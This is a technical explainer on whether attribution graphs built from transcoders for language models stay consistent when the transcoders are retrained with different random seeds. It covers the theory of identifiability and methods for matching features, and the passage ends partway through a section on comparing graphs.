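# Do attribution graphs stay the same when transcoders are retrained with a different random seed?

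## How an attribution graph is built, and where the seed enters

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model arrived at one output on one prompt. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt (words or pieces of words), the candidate outputs, and learned units called features. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or capital cities. The edges show how strongly one node directly raises or lowers the value of another. Researchers at Anthropic published the current form of the method in March 2025, and other groups, including EleutherAI and Goodfire, have since built their own versions for open models.

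The features come from a transcoder, a separate network that researchers train on the language model's internal activity. Training starts from random numbers fixed by a seed, so the same recipe with a different seed produces a different transcoder, and possibly a different graph for the same prompt. Sparse autoencoders, which are closely related to transcoders, learn mostly different features when only the seed changes. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses this finding as the starting point for its own test.

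### The model and its transcoders

Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each token separately with a large set of neurons. Each part adds its output to the token's vector, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier parts. This sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model uses the last token's vector to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The logits determine the probabilities for the next token.

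Neurons would be the obvious nodes for a graph. On the usual account they make poor ones, because a single neuron typically responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) offers a substitute: it takes the model's activation at one point and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions out of a large learned stock. A transcoder has the same architecture and a different target. It reads what goes into an MLP and tries to produce what comes out. For an MLP input x it computes

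z = f(Wx + b) and T(x) = Dz + c

Each row of W is one feature's encoder direction, which detects, and the matching column of D is its decoder direction, which writes. The function f sets most entries of z to zero. The entries that remain are the active features, and their values are the activations. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained such networks by minimizing

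‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term is the squared error and the second, weighted by λ, penalizes activity so that few features fire at once. The gain over SAEs lies in what happens between layers. An SAE feature that passes through an MLP acts on a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and the tracing gets lost there. A transcoder stands in for the whole MLP, so a feature in one layer connects straight to a feature in a later one.

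Anthropic's own graphs use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each CLT feature reads from one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, with a separate decoder direction for each. This shortens the paths in the graph. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports that ordinary per-layer transcoders gave a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features, which the CLT replaced with features at layer 1.

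Replacing all of a model's MLPs with transcoders produces a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement model built with the largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of test prompts. That is not close enough to explain one particular output, so Ameisen and colleagues build a *local* replacement model for each prompt, which adds the transcoder's errors back in as constants. It reproduces every activation and output of the original exactly on that prompt, but the constants would be wrong on any other.

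### One graph, from prompt to path

The standard example is a prompt that breaks off just before naming the capital of the state that Dallas is in. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model of Anthropic's, completes it with "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated whether the model computes "Texas" as an intermediate step or has memorized the answer.

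The tracer runs the model on the prompt and records each MLP's input and output. It then feeds the recorded inputs to the transcoder's encoders, and each feature with a nonzero activation at a given token becomes a node. Anthropic's largest CLT for Haiku has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active per token, so a ten-token prompt gives about 2,350 feature nodes.

With the MLPs replaced, two nonlinear parts of the model remain between features: the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, and the normalization denominators, which rescale the vectors. The tracer freezes both at the values they took on this run. Each feature's encoder score is then a linear function of the nodes before it, so the direct effect of one node on another has an exact value. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what information attention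 moved but not why attention moved it.

The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s → t) = a × dᵀJe

Here a is the source's activation, d its decoder direction, e the target's encoder direction, and J the Jacobian, a matrix describing how a small change at the source's place in the model would carry over to the target's place with everything nonlinear frozen. If the source and target are at the same token and attention plays no part, J is little more than a rescaling, and the edge is roughly a times the dot product of d and e. Attention adds further routes, and J sums over all of them. A CLT feature writes at several layers, so its edge sums one such term for each layer it writes to before the target reads. For example, with invented numbers, a Dallas feature with activation 4 and dᵀJe = 0.5 adds 2 to the score of a Texas feature.

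In practice, one backward pass through the frozen model computes all the edges into a target node, as Hanna and Ameisen (2026) describe in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. The pass starts from the target's encoder direction, placed at the point where the target reads, and collects the effects of all earlier nodes. For a logit, the starting direction is that token's output direction minus the average output direction over the vocabulary.

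The graph has one error node for each layer and token, which holds the part of the MLP's output that the transcoder's features failed to reproduce. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, and nobody can interpret them. The largest Haiku CLT had a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7%. On one obfuscated jailbreak prompt, almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, which made the refusal features impossible to trace back.

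At this point even a short prompt can have millions of edges, and the tracer prunes. It takes the absolute value of each edge, rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1, and puts the results in a matrix A. The matrix A² then holds the strength of all two-step chains, A³ that of the three-step chains, and

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

gives the influence of every node on every other along all chains together. The tracer ranks nodes by their influence on the logits and keeps the top ones until they account for 80% of the total, then does the same for edges at 98%. By Ameisen and colleagues' estimate this cuts the nodes about tenfold and the edges about five hundredfold. They call the thresholds arbitrary, and the choice shows: one of their acronym prompts keeps 55 nodes at the 80% setting and 236 at 95%.

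The remaining features include many near-duplicates, which a person sorts into supernodes, groups of features that do the same job on this prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering and found that no automatic method covered all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) is an example of later work that automates part of the sorting. In the Haiku graph, Lindsey and colleagues labeled groups for Dallas, Texas, "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The Dallas group excites the Texas group, and Texas and "capital" together lead to "say Austin" and so to the output. A shortcut also runs from Dallas to Austin, bypassing Texas.

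An attribution graph is a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers tested it there. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and left the "say a capital" features mostly unchanged. Suppressing the Texas features while switching on California features, taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, made the model answer "Sacramento". *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the open-source library that most outside groups use, repeats the experiment on Google's small open model Gemma-2 2B. The swap made "Sacramento" the top answer at 30% and reduced "Austin", previously the top answer, from 44% to 9%. The paper's published graph has six features in the Texas supernode, all at the Dallas token, in layers 4, 7, 14, 16, 19 and 20. A joint review by five organizations (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues) reports that the shortcut also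 appears in Gemma.

So the Texas step appears in two different language models with separately trained transcoders. That is encouraging, but it doesn't test whether the step would still appear if one model's transcoders were retrained with a different seed.

### What a new seed changes

The seed enters before any of this, when transcoder training begins. Ameisen and colleagues draw each encoder weight at random between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of features, and draw the decoder weights in a similar way. They also shuffle the training data token by token, so a seed can set the order of the data as well as the starting weights. The two can be varied separately. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) trained SAEs from six initialization seeds, plus a pair that share their starting weights and differ only in data order.

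When the transcoder is retrained with a new seed, the language model, training text, number of features, sparsity rule, prompt and pruning thresholds all stay the same. As Hanna and Ameisen note, the language model is frozen while the transcoder trains. Retraining the language model with a new seed would be a different experiment, because it would produce a second model with its own weights. That model might solve the Dallas prompt in another way, so two different graphs could both be right. When only the transcoder is retrained, both graphs describe the same model's computation on the same prompt. If one graph shows a Texas step that matters and the other shows none, at least one of them omits part of that computation or adds something that isn't in it.

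A new seed cannot change some parts of the graph. J comes from the original model's frozen run, so it is the same under every seed, as are the direct edges from prompt tokens to logits before pruning rescales them. Each MLP's output vector at each token is also the same, whichever transcoder is trained to imitate it. The features' contributions, the transcoder's constant term and the error node must add up to that vector. A new seed can only change how this total is divided, either among different features or between features and error.

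This also means that two graphs can differ in their details without either being wrong, since the same sum can be broken down correctly in many ways. Perfect agreement wouldn't prove a graph right, either. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues point out that transcoders can break up geometric structure in a model. For example, other work suggests that models add numbers using a helix-like representation, while graphs for the same task show lookup tables. If the training objective causes this, transcoders retrained with a new seed may well produce the same error.

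The direct test would retrain a model's whole set of transcoders under several seeds and compare the resulting graphs prompt by prompt. No published study appears to have done this, probably in part because of the compute required. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) takes about 210 hours on an H100 GPU for 2 million features on Gemma 2 2B, and about 3,800 hours for 5 million features on the 9B model. Each additional seed would take as long again. There are also no ready-made pairs to compare. Li trained new sparse autoencoders because no public release offered a second seed, and the two CLT sets that Hanna and colleagues released for Gemma 2 2B differ in size. Hanna and colleagues list the similarity of circuits found with different decompositions of one model among the research directions their library opens up. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*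 reports the closest transcoder experiment, but it compares the features of two seeds at a single layer of Gemma 3 4B, not whole graphs.

### Five levels of agreement

Whether two graphs "stay the same" depends on how closely one looks. The evidence bears on five levels, from the finest to the coarsest.

1. Features. Does each active feature in one graph have a counterpart in the other? The numbering is no help, because feature 13154 of layer 4 in one run has nothing to do with feature 13154 in the next. A researcher has to match features by their directions or by the text they respond to.

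2. Edges. Given matched features at both ends, is the edge between them about as strong? It may not be. Suppose the second seed splits the invented Dallas feature from earlier into two, each with activation 2 and the same directions. Each now adds 1 to the Texas score where the single feature added 2. The total is unchanged and no single edge matches.

3. Paths. Does the same chain lead from the Dallas token through a Texas feature to the Austin logit, and does it carry a similar share of the influence? One missing link breaks the chain, even when every other feature and edge has its match.

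4. Supernodes. Is there a group of features that does the Texas job, with similar connections to the other groups? Six features in one seed might correspond to four in another, with no good one-to-one match among them. Agreement here is easier to reach and harder to trust, since the person drawing the groups can draw them to fit.

5. The conclusion about the model. Would a researcher holding either graph say that the model goes through Texas, with a shortcut alongside, and would suppressing the Texas group found under each seed have the same effect on the answer?

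Disagreement can be harmless at the first two levels, as the split Dallas feature shows, but not at the fifth. A second seed might have changed the conclusions of some published results. When Lindsey and colleagues studied how Haiku writes rhyming couplets, they found features for the planned rhyme word in only about half the poems they examined. They could not tell whether the model doesn't always plan or the transcoder lacked features for the missing words. If a retrained transcoder had found such a feature in one of the other poems, and suppressing it had changed the rhyme, this would have shown that the original transcoder missed the planned word in that poem.

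## What theory says about two dictionaries for one model

A dictionary is the set of features learned by a transcoder or a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Two dictionaries can have very different weights and still be equivalent. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that shuffling the rows of an SAE's encoder, and the columns of its decoder to match, produces a copy that computes the same function from the same features. An attribution graph built from the copy has the same nodes and edges under new labels.

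Differences of scale are nearly as harmless. Suppose the function f is a ReLU, which keeps positive scores and sets negative ones to zero. Doubling a feature's encoder direction and bias doubles its activation, and halving its decoder direction then keeps its output the same. The edges out of the feature don't change, and although the edges into it double, pruning cancels this by rescaling the edges into every node to sum to 1. Standard SAE training prevents this kind of rescaling by holding every decoder direction at length 1. Features also can't be rescaled freely under TopK, which keeps only the k features with the largest encoder scores at each token, because doubling one feature's score can push another out of the top k.

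Order and scale don't account for everything a new seed can change, though.

### A training problem with many solutions

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, analyze the training loss of SAEs and transcoders together. They assume that a model's activations are sums of true features, each with its own direction and each absent on most inputs. Their approximate loss, which treats the features one at a time, is zero exactly when

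vᵢ = D f(Wuᵢ) for every true feature i

where uᵢ is the feature's direction in the MLP's input and vᵢ its direction in the MLP's output. If the dictionary has more learned features than there are true ones, many encoders W and decoders D satisfy these equations. One solution gives each true feature its own learned feature. Others have the same zero loss and contain none of the true features.

Training may not reach zero loss. The loss is nonconvex, so gradient descent can stop at different places depending on where it starts. Tang and colleagues give a small example with two true features at right angles and two learned ones. The first learned feature fires for both true features and outputs their average, while the second never fires. The gradient is zero there even though the loss is 1. A learned feature that blends the two true features in unequal proportions can have the same loss, so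 the loss doesn't determine which blend a run ends with. Tang and colleagues prove that a similar stopping point exists for every way of grouping true features together that an encoder can implement.

Their model of a transcoder is simpler than a real one because it assumes that the MLP's input and output contain the same features with the same activations, whereas a real MLP computes things that its input did not yet contain. Transcoders still did badly in their synthetic test, which had 1,000 true features in 768 dimensions. A TopK SAE recovered 84.9% of the features and a transcoder recovered 23.6%. An SAE with a ReLU recovered none at the same threshold, so the sparsity rule also matters a great deal. Recovery of the true features tends to go together with agreement between seeds, though the two are different measures. In the synthetic experiments in *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues,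 2026), the similarity between two seeds' decoder directions correlated at 0.90 with their similarity to the true directions.

When features form a hierarchy, training can also split or merge them in different ways. In an example from Tang and colleagues, one learned feature might respond to border collies and another to all other dogs. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) shows such a split in SAEs trained on text embeddings. In an SAE with 512 features, one feature for the prefix "a" fired on 96% of the "ab" examples. With 2,048 features, the corresponding feature fired on only 24% of them, and there was a separate "ab" feature that included some of the "a" direction. These SAEs differed in dictionary size, but two seeds of the same size could plausibly split features differently too.

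Peng and colleagues also discuss an identity with awkward consequences for graphs. Suppose a child feature, such as Dallas, fires only when its parent, such as "Texas city", also fires. With activations z₁ for the parent and z₂ for the child, and directions a₁ and a₂,

z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = (z₁ + λz₂)a₁ + z₂(a₂ − λa₁)

for any λ ≥ 0. Both sides use two features, which fire on exactly the same inputs. Now let the parent have activation 2 and the child 3, and let each add 1 to a downstream Texas feature per unit of activation. The parent contributes 2 and the child 3. Rewritten with λ = 1, the parent contributes 5 and the child nothing. Two seeds could therefore agree on when the Dallas feature is active and disagree on whether it has an edge to Texas.

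### One activation in two bases

The same thing can happen without any hierarchy. Suppose the dictionary from seed A writes an activation as 3d₁ + 1d₂, where d₁ and d₂ have length 1 and are at right angles. The dictionary from seed B instead has

b₁ = (d₁ + d₂)/√2 and b₂ = (d₁ − d₂)/√2

which span the same plane, turned by 45 degrees. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly. The table follows their effect on one target feature. The edge weight is the effect per unit of activation, and the contribution, which is the edge in the attribution graph, is the weight times the activation.

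| | d₁ (seed A) | d₂ (seed A) | b₁ (seed B) | b₂ (seed B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 3 | 1 | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| Edge weight | 1 | −0.5 | 0.354 | 1.061 |
| Contribution | 3 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The total is 2.5 under both seeds, but only seed A has an inhibitory edge. A researcher with graph A would conclude that d₂ inhibits the target, and an ablation would support this, because removing d₂ raises the target's score from 2.5 to 3. Under seed B, removing either feature lowers the score. Removing both features has the same effect under both seeds, so a researcher who treats the pair as one supernode would find no difference between the seeds.

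The sparsity rule does little to determine which dictionary is learned. Each seed uses two features, so TopK gives no reason to choose one over the other. An L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the activations, slightly favors A, at 4.00 against 4.24, but this depends on the particular activations. If those in A were 3 and 2, the penalty would favor B, at 4.24 against 5.00. Still, an L1 penalty breaks ties, which may be partly why Paulo and Belrose found ReLU SAEs trained with one to be more stable across seeds than TopK SAEs. Something like this example also seems to occur in practice. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that features which don't recur across seeds are concentrated in subspaces that do.

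Other inputs can make one basis better than the other. If d₁ sometimes occurs alone, A represents it with one feature and B with two. If d₂ occurs alone, B needs a negative activation of b₂, which ReLU and TopK both forbid. The two bases are equally good only if d₁ and d₂ always occur together, with d₁ at least as strong as d₂.

### When two dictionaries must coincide

Identifiability results turn this observation into general conditions. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, call an SAE nearly identifiable if two independent training runs on unlimited data must give nearly the same decoder directions and the same activations, apart from order and sign. (Sign matters only for variants that allow negative activations.)

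The oldest requirement is the spark condition, which concerns only the dictionary. It holds when no two different sets of activations, each with at most k nonzero entries, produce the same vector. A dictionary containing d₁, d₂, b₁ and b₂ would violate it for k = 2, since 3d₁ + 1d₂ and 2.83b₁ + 1.41b₂ are the same vector. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) adapt a classical theorem to show that two SAE dictionaries are identical up to order and scale if both satisfy the spark condition and exactly reconstruct a suitable collection of activation vectors, using at most k features per vector. They argue that TopK training pushes toward these conditions because it fixes k, reduces reconstruction error and rewards an encoder that recovers the activations behind a decoded vector.

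The theorem's collection is very large. Its size is k times the square of the number of ways to choose k features, which is 940,800 vectors for 16 features with k = 3. For the SAEs that Li trained, with 16,384 features and k = 32, it is about 10²⁰⁰ vectors, but Li trained each SAE on only about 200 million. A collection of the theorem's size is sufficient, but a far smaller one may be enough. In a toy test with 16 true features and only 50,000 samples, Song and colleagues' TopK SAE matched the true directions with an average cosine of 0.97.

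Nelson and colleagues replace the spark condition with conditions on the data the SAE actually sees:

- The reconstruction error is small on almost every input.
- The decoder directions active on any two inputs, taken together, are close to orthogonal. Precisely, (1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖² for any activations z of those features, with a small δ.
- Features occur in varied company. Any feature can be the only one that two inputs share, and no two features always occur together.
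- The activations of features that fire together vary freely, so they are not locked in a fixed ratio.

Under these conditions, the two dictionaries and their activations on each input are the same except for order, sign, and a discrepancy that goes to zero as the reconstruction error does. Seeds A and B meet the first two conditions, but they fail the third if d₁ and d₂ always occur together.

These theorems assume that the dictionary is big enough for all the true features. Peng and colleagues ask what happens when it isn't. Their answer is that a dictionary with m features recovers the most common ones, provided its loss is within a constant factor of the best possible. A true feature is safe if

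pᵢ ≥ C·T(m)

where pᵢ is the probability that it is active, C is a constant, and T(m) is the sum of these probabilities for all features beyond the m most common. This holds for any dictionary with a low enough loss, so it applies to two seeds as well: they should share the common features and may differ on the rare ones. The guarantee is weak. If frequencies fall with the square of a feature's rank, a dictionary of 16,384 features is sure to recover only on the order of 128. Peng and colleagues report that simulations recover a much larger fraction. For hierarchies they prove only that the dictionary recovers when each feature fires, and the identity above shows why directions are harder to pin down.

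### Why trained transcoders may fall short

The theorems need errors near zero, but real transcoders have substantial errors, such as 21.7% for the largest Haiku dictionary. Nobody knows the right dictionary size either. Song and colleagues used synthetic data to test SAEs that were too large and too small. With 160 learned features for 80 true ones, the SAEs matched the true directions well (0.95) but each other less well (0.77), because several learned features could represent the same true one and the selection varied by seed. With 80 learned features for 800 true ones, these scores fell to 0.75 and 0.60.

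A dictionary can fail to recover the true features even when it has exactly as many features as the data. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, a TopK SAE's decoder directions had an average cosine of 0.98 with the true directions when both had 3,072 features, but only 0.18 when both had 12,288. Recovery also fell when a few features were common and most were rare, as is likely in language.

The encoder is a separate problem, because one matrix multiplication and a cutoff are often not enough to find the right sparse combination of features. When Choi and colleagues kept the 3,072-feature dictionary fixed and computed the best activations for each input by a slower method, the correlation with the true activations rose from 0.86 to 0.95. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct equally well while activating different features, so a stable dictionary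 doesn't guarantee stable activations. Because the nodes of an attribution graph are active features, transcoders trained with two seeds could have the same features and still produce graphs with different nodes.

Nelson and colleagues showed how large the effect can be in an experiment on synthetic data. They trained SAEs with a version of TopK that allows negative activations. After matching, decoder directions from two seeds had an average cosine of 0.935, but only 49% of the features active in either seed were active in both. A slower solver using the same dictionaries raised this overlap to 91%, so most of the disagreement came from the encoders. An SAE with a five-step encoder, also trained to keep its directions apart, reached 99.7%. However, on activations from Pythia-160M, a small open language model, the five-step version had the lowest error but worse agreement between seeds. Nelson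 and colleagues suspect that the optimization is the cause.

The identifiability theorems are about SAEs, which reconstruct their own input, whereas transcoders predict an MLP's output from its input. If a transcoder reproduced that output exactly, the same arguments would determine its decoder directions and activations, however it computed them. They wouldn't necessarily determine its encoder directions, which affect the edges into each feature. For example, suppose an upstream feature has the same activation whenever a target feature fires. The target's encoder can read the upstream feature, or leave it out and make up the difference with its bias. The target's activation on those inputs is the same either way, but the graph has an edge between the two features only if the encoder reads the upstream one.

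### Rewriting one seed's graph as another's

Two graphs can contain the same information even if no feature in one has a match in the other. Li proved a theorem about this for SAEs at two neighboring layers. Put the upstream decoder directions in the columns of D and the downstream encoder directions in the rows of E. The matrix of all edge weights is then

W = EJD

where J is the Jacobian, which is the same for every seed. Suppose each decoder direction of seed A is a combination of seed B's, and likewise for the encoder directions, so that D_A = D_B·M and E_A = N·E_B. Substituting both into the formula for seed A's graph leaves seed B's graph in the middle:

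W_A = N·W_B·M

So M and N translate one seed's graph into the other's. The theorem holds without a one-to-one matching between the dictionaries, which can have different sizes.

In the two-basis example, d₁ = (b₁ + b₂)/√2 and d₂ = (b₁ − b₂)/√2, and N is not needed because the target is the same. The weight for d₁ is (0.354 + 1.061)/√2 = 1, and the weight for d₂ is (0.354 − 1.061)/√2 = −0.5. B's graph therefore contains the inhibitory edge from d₂ as a difference between two positive edges.

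A dictionary with many more features than dimensions normally spans the whole space, so some M will exist, and its existence alone tells us little. M becomes informative when each of A's features needs only a few of B's, so Li fits sparse maps. If every set of 2s directions in B is linearly independent, a feature of A has at most one exact representation that uses s or fewer of B's directions.

Li's fitted maps also allow only positive weights, which is a real restriction here. The best positive approximation to d₂ is 0.71b₁, and the edge weight comes out as +0.25 instead of −0.5. Inexact maps in general leave a remainder. Let R be the part of seed A's encoder directions that N fails to reproduce, and Q the part of its decoder directions that M fails to reproduce. The error in the translated graph is then exactly

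R·J·D_A + N·E_B·J·Q

so a poor fit for the directions can become a wrong sign on an edge.

### The margin

The theorem uses all the features in both dictionaries, but an attribution graph keeps only the active ones. With the inactive features dropped, the translation is still exact if the maps put no weight on features that are active in A's terms but inactive in B. Suppose b₂ just misses the cutoff in seed B, so it is missing from the graph for this prompt although it is still in B's dictionary. B's graph then has only the edge from b₁, and the translation gives 0.25 for both d₁ and d₂ instead of the correct weights, 1 and −0.5.

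How easily this happens depends on the feature's margin, the distance of its encoder score from the cutoff. Let p be the feature's score at a token, and let θₖ and θₖ₊₁ be the kth and (k+1)th largest scores there. Li defines the margin under TopK as

μ = p − max(θₖ₊₁, 0) for an active feature

μ = p − max(θₖ, 0) for an inactive feature

Barring ties, the margin is positive exactly when the feature is active. Under a plain ReLU, the margin is the score. Suppose instead that k = 2 and the three largest scores are 2.83 for b₁, 1.41 for b₂ and 1.38 for a third feature. The margins are then 1.45, 0.03 and −0.03. If a retrained encoder scored the third feature 0.04 higher, that feature would replace b₂ in the graph.

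Under TopK such a swap is abrupt, because the activation of b₂ drops from 1.41 to zero and its contribution of 1.5 vanishes. Under a ReLU an activation shrinks to zero gradually, so a feature contributes almost nothing just before it drops out. In Li's trained SAEs, restricting each graph to its own active features removed much of the translated graph, mostly on features just below the cutoff.

### From two layers to a chain

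The algebra of Li's theorem also works for an edge between two transcoder features, since that edge has the same form. But the theorem covers a single step from one layer to the next, and a path in an attribution graph may pass through several transcoders.

Consider a path from layer 1 to layer 3 through a transcoder at layer 2. Its effect depends on the product D₂S₂E₂, where S₂ keeps only the active features. This product is the transcoder's slope, the rate at which its output changes with its input while the same features stay active. Training two transcoders to imitate one MLP makes their outputs similar but doesn't directly make their slopes similar, just as two curves can pass through one point at different angles. Suppose M relates the two seeds' decoders at layer 2 and N relates their encoders. The slopes agree whenever M·S_A·N = S_B, where S_A and S_B are the two seeds' versions of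 S₂. Reordering the features satisfies this condition, and so does the two-basis example if the encoders turn along with the decoders and both features are active under both seeds. Maps fitted separately to encoders and decoders may not satisfy it.

Li tested chains within a single seed, using SAEs at three layers. The task was to predict how a change at the first layer would alter the activations at the third, with error measured on a scale where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is no better than predicting no change. The error was 0.884 when the prediction went through the middle SAE's features, compared with 0.053 when it went through the language model's own activations. Predictions through the features are much less accurate because the middle SAE's reconstruction error also changes, and the chain leaves that change out. Transcoder graphs leave it out too, since their error nodes have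 no incoming edges, and each seed would leave out a different part. The omission probably matters less there, because the residual stream carries much of the effect around the MLPs.

Cross-layer transcoders give shorter paths, which leaves fewer places for the graphs from two seeds to differ. However, a single map M would have to fit all of a feature's decoder directions at once.

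## Methods for matching features and comparing graphs

To compare the graphs from two seeds, a researcher first matches the features of one dictionary to those of the other, then measures how well the graphs agree under that matching. Both steps can be done in several reasonable ways, which can give very different results for the same pair of graphs.

### Matching by direction

The simplest rule pairs each feature with its nearest neighbor in the other dictionary. If d is a decoder direction from seed A and d′ one from seed B, their similarity is the decoder cosine

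cos(d, d′) = d·d′ / (‖d‖ ‖d′‖)

and the nearest neighbor of d is the direction in B with the highest cosine. The match counts only if the cosine is above a threshold. Li uses 0.9, while EleutherAI uses 0.7 for the stricter kind of matching described below. The difference is larger than it looks. The squared cosine is the share of one direction's squared length that lies along the other, so a match at 0.9 leaves 19% unaccounted for and a match at 0.7 leaves 51%.

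Nearest-neighbor matching lets several features share a partner. This is reasonable when one feature from seed B is split into several in seed A, but it can also overstate the overlap. If ten features of A are near-copies of one feature of B, all ten count as matched, even if A and B have nothing else in common. Li therefore measures the overlap from each side and averages the two.

One-to-one matching rules out shared partners. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing π that maximizes the total similarity

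Σᵢ cos(dᵢ, d′π(i))

with each feature used once. It has to pair every feature, so features with no real counterpart get whatever is left over, and the result means little without a threshold. It can also give a feature its second-best partner because this raises the total. If B split one of A's features in two, only one half can be its partner, and the other half has to go elsewhere.

The algorithm is slow on large dictionaries because its running time grows with the cube of the number of features. With 131,000 features, it took EleutherAI eight hours and more than 300 GB of memory. Matching only the features that are active on one prompt would take little compute, but it is safer to match the whole dictionaries first and then check which partners are active. Otherwise, if a feature's true counterpart were inactive on that prompt, the algorithm would pair the feature with something else,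 and a missing node would look like a changed one.

A feature's decoder direction describes what the feature writes, but not when the feature fires. EleutherAI therefore counts a feature as shared only if its match has a cosine above 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder. On two SAEs with 32,000 features, they ran the Hungarian algorithm once on the encoders and once on the decoders. The average cosine was 0.72 for features given the same match in both runs and 0.33 for the rest. They chose 0.7 because it excludes over 99% of the features on which the two runs disagreed.

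Requiring both the encoder and decoder directions to match matters more for graphs than for lists of features, because a decoder match alone gives no reason to expect the edges into a feature to agree. In a transcoder, the decoder direction is in the MLP's output space and the encoder direction is in its input space, and one can match without the other. With a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a researcher also has to decide whether all of a feature's decoder directions must match or only their average.

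### Sparse maps

The sparse maps from the previous section write each vector of A as a weighted sum of a few vectors of B. Li fits them with a greedy method called orthogonal matching pursuit, separately for decoder and encoder directions. For a vector v of length 1, it works as follows:

1. Start with the whole of v as the remainder.
2. Add the vector of B that points most nearly in the direction of the remainder.
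3. Refit the weights of all the vectors chosen so far, allowing no negative weights, and recompute the remainder.
4. Repeat until the remainder's length is at most 0.436, the map has used 32 vectors, or no further vector helps.

0.436 is the remainder that a single match at cosine 0.9 would leave. Requiring the weights to be nonnegative ensures that the map produces no negative activations when it translates A's activations into B's features.

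Greedy search can miss an exact combination of vectors. Suppose v is the sum of two vectors in B, scaled to length 1, and B also contains a third vector close to v. The search selects the third vector first and, if the tolerance is loose, stops there and reports a near-copy instead of the exact combination of two.

A more general difficulty is that the fit improves as the map uses more vectors. Li tried several limits on pairs of SAE seeds and measured how much of one seed's graph the maps could reproduce from the other's, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The score was 0.246 with one vector, 0.403 with four, 0.521 with sixteen and 0.568 with thirty-two. It was still rising at thirty-two, so such a score is hard to interpret unless the limit is stated. One-to-one matching with the Hungarian algorithm scored 0.221, close to the one-vector score, so forbidding shared partners lowers the score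 much less than forbidding combinations does.

### Matching by context

The third approach compares the text on which features fire, rather than their weights. In its simplest form, it divides the number of tokens on which both features are active by the number on which at least one is. This works between seeds because both transcoders can be run on the same language model and the same text. It fails when two features respond to the same thing but fire strongly on different examples of it.

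Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, deal with this by measuring how far apart the contexts are. They take the 500 tokens on which a feature fires most strongly, give each a weight proportional to the activation, and represent each token by the model's hidden state there. The distance between two features is the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one set of weights into the other:

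W = min over π of Σ πₚq · c(zₚ, z′q)

Here zₚ and z′q are the hidden states at token p of the first feature and token q of the second, c is the Euclidean distance between them, and πₚq is the amount of weight moved from p to q. The amounts moved from each p must sum to the first feature's weight at p, and the amounts moved to each q must sum to the second feature's weight at q.

For example, suppose one feature has weight 0.75 on a mention of Dallas and 0.25 on a mention of Houston, and another has 0.5 on each. If the hidden states of the two mentions are 4 apart, the optimal plan moves 0.25 of the weight from Dallas to Houston, and the distance is 0.25 × 4 = 1. Two features that fire on different mentions of Dallas would also be close, even with no tokens in common. Computing this distance for every pair of features would take too long, so Cao and colleagues first shortlist the 25 features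 with the nearest average hidden state.

They tested the method between layers rather than between seeds. When they matched SAE features at layers 12 and 13 of Gemma-2 2B, a language model judged 58.6% of the Wasserstein matches similar, compared with 20.4% for decoder cosine. Between layers 5 and 6 of GPT-2, the figures were 68.2% and 66.2%. Their main objection to decoder cosine is that different layers represent things differently. That objection doesn't apply to two seeds at the same layer, so the Wasserstein method's advantage may be smaller there. The test closest to the two-seed case used features for single-digit addition, all from one SAE at one layer. Ten volunteers, who didn't know which method had produced which match, rated the Wasserstein matches well above those of the other methods.

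Much of the gain seems to come from using contexts at all. A simpler version that compares only the average hidden states scored 55.2% on layers 12 and 13, and it beat the full method between layers 12 and 25, at 39.6% against 33.6%. Neither version compares what features write, so both can match two features that fire on the same text but have opposite effects. Both also leave out weak activations, which matter in graphs because features near the cutoff are the most likely to be active under one seed and not the other.

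The matching can also vary when the dictionaries stay the same. In a later experiment, Cao and colleagues reran their method with the same settings and got the same match for 86% to 98% of features, depending on the layers. They prove that errors in the estimated distances can't change a match if the second-closest candidate is farther away than the closest by more than twice the largest error. A researcher comparing seeds could set aside matches that don't meet this condition.

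### Comparing graphs once features match

The most basic comparison counts nodes. The Jaccard index is the number of items two sets share divided by the number in either. For feature nodes,

J = m / (n_A + n_B − m)

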